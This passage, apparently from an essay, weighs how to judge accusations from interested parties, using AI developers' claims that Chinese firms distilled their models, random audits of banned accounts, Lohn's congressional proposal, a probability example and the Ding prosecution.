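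Releasing data can make a speaker's honesty almost irrelevant. Without publishing everything, a developer could let an auditor choose banned accounts at random, check how the developer linked them to a Chinese firm, and report how often the link was convincing. The choice should be random because a company that picks its own examples will pick the best ones. Customer privacy would be a weak reason to refuse such an audit if it were confidential.

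Finally, people can compare the remedy with the harm, as Stout did in objecting that a ban on open-weight models would not address false accounts. They can also ask whether the accuser would want the same policy if the accusation were false. OpenAI plainly would still have wanted the fair use protection it requested.

Lohn's proposal does better on this test. He told the congressional commission that AI developers warn that China is freeloading on American investment while they seek energy, financial backing and relief from regulation. He argued that Congress should demand assurances that the developers can protect their technology before helping them. A company that truly fears theft should accept this condition more readily than one that mainly wants the subsidies. But a company's support for a poorly chosen remedy doesn't make its accusation false, since victims of real crimes also ask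 for things that wouldn't help.

### When nearly all the evidence comes from interested parties

A critic can reply that these distinctions assume neutral facts, and that there are hardly any. The developers own the logs and decide which accounts to investigate, what pattern of use counts as distillation, and when they have enough evidence to name a company. Intelligence agencies choose which communications to collect and which conclusions to publish, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. By the time the public hears that something happened, people with a stake in the matter have already made several judgments about it. On this view, even whether something happened is partly a matter of interpretation, so nobody can accept the evidence while setting aside the views of those who supplied it.

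The probability calculation doesn't get around this, because someone has to supply its numbers. Consider again the speaker who warns 90 percent of the time when a threat is real. A critic might guess that the same speaker warns 85 percent of the time when it isn't, which would leave a listener 51 percent confident that the threat is real. A defender might guess 20 percent, which would raise that confidence to 82 percent. The true figure depends on how often the speaker has warned of threats that didn't exist, and with espionage that is often impossible to establish.

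This objection is a good one against the public case on distillation, which no independent party has publicly tested. It is weaker where an opponent has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Google and the FBI supplied much of the case against Ding, and both had interests in it, yet the court rejected part of that case and kept the rest. It could not have done so if the evidence were inseparable from the accusers' interpretation of it. Moonshot and the other accused firms could also challenge the evidence against them, because American developers and agencies do not control the firms' training records.
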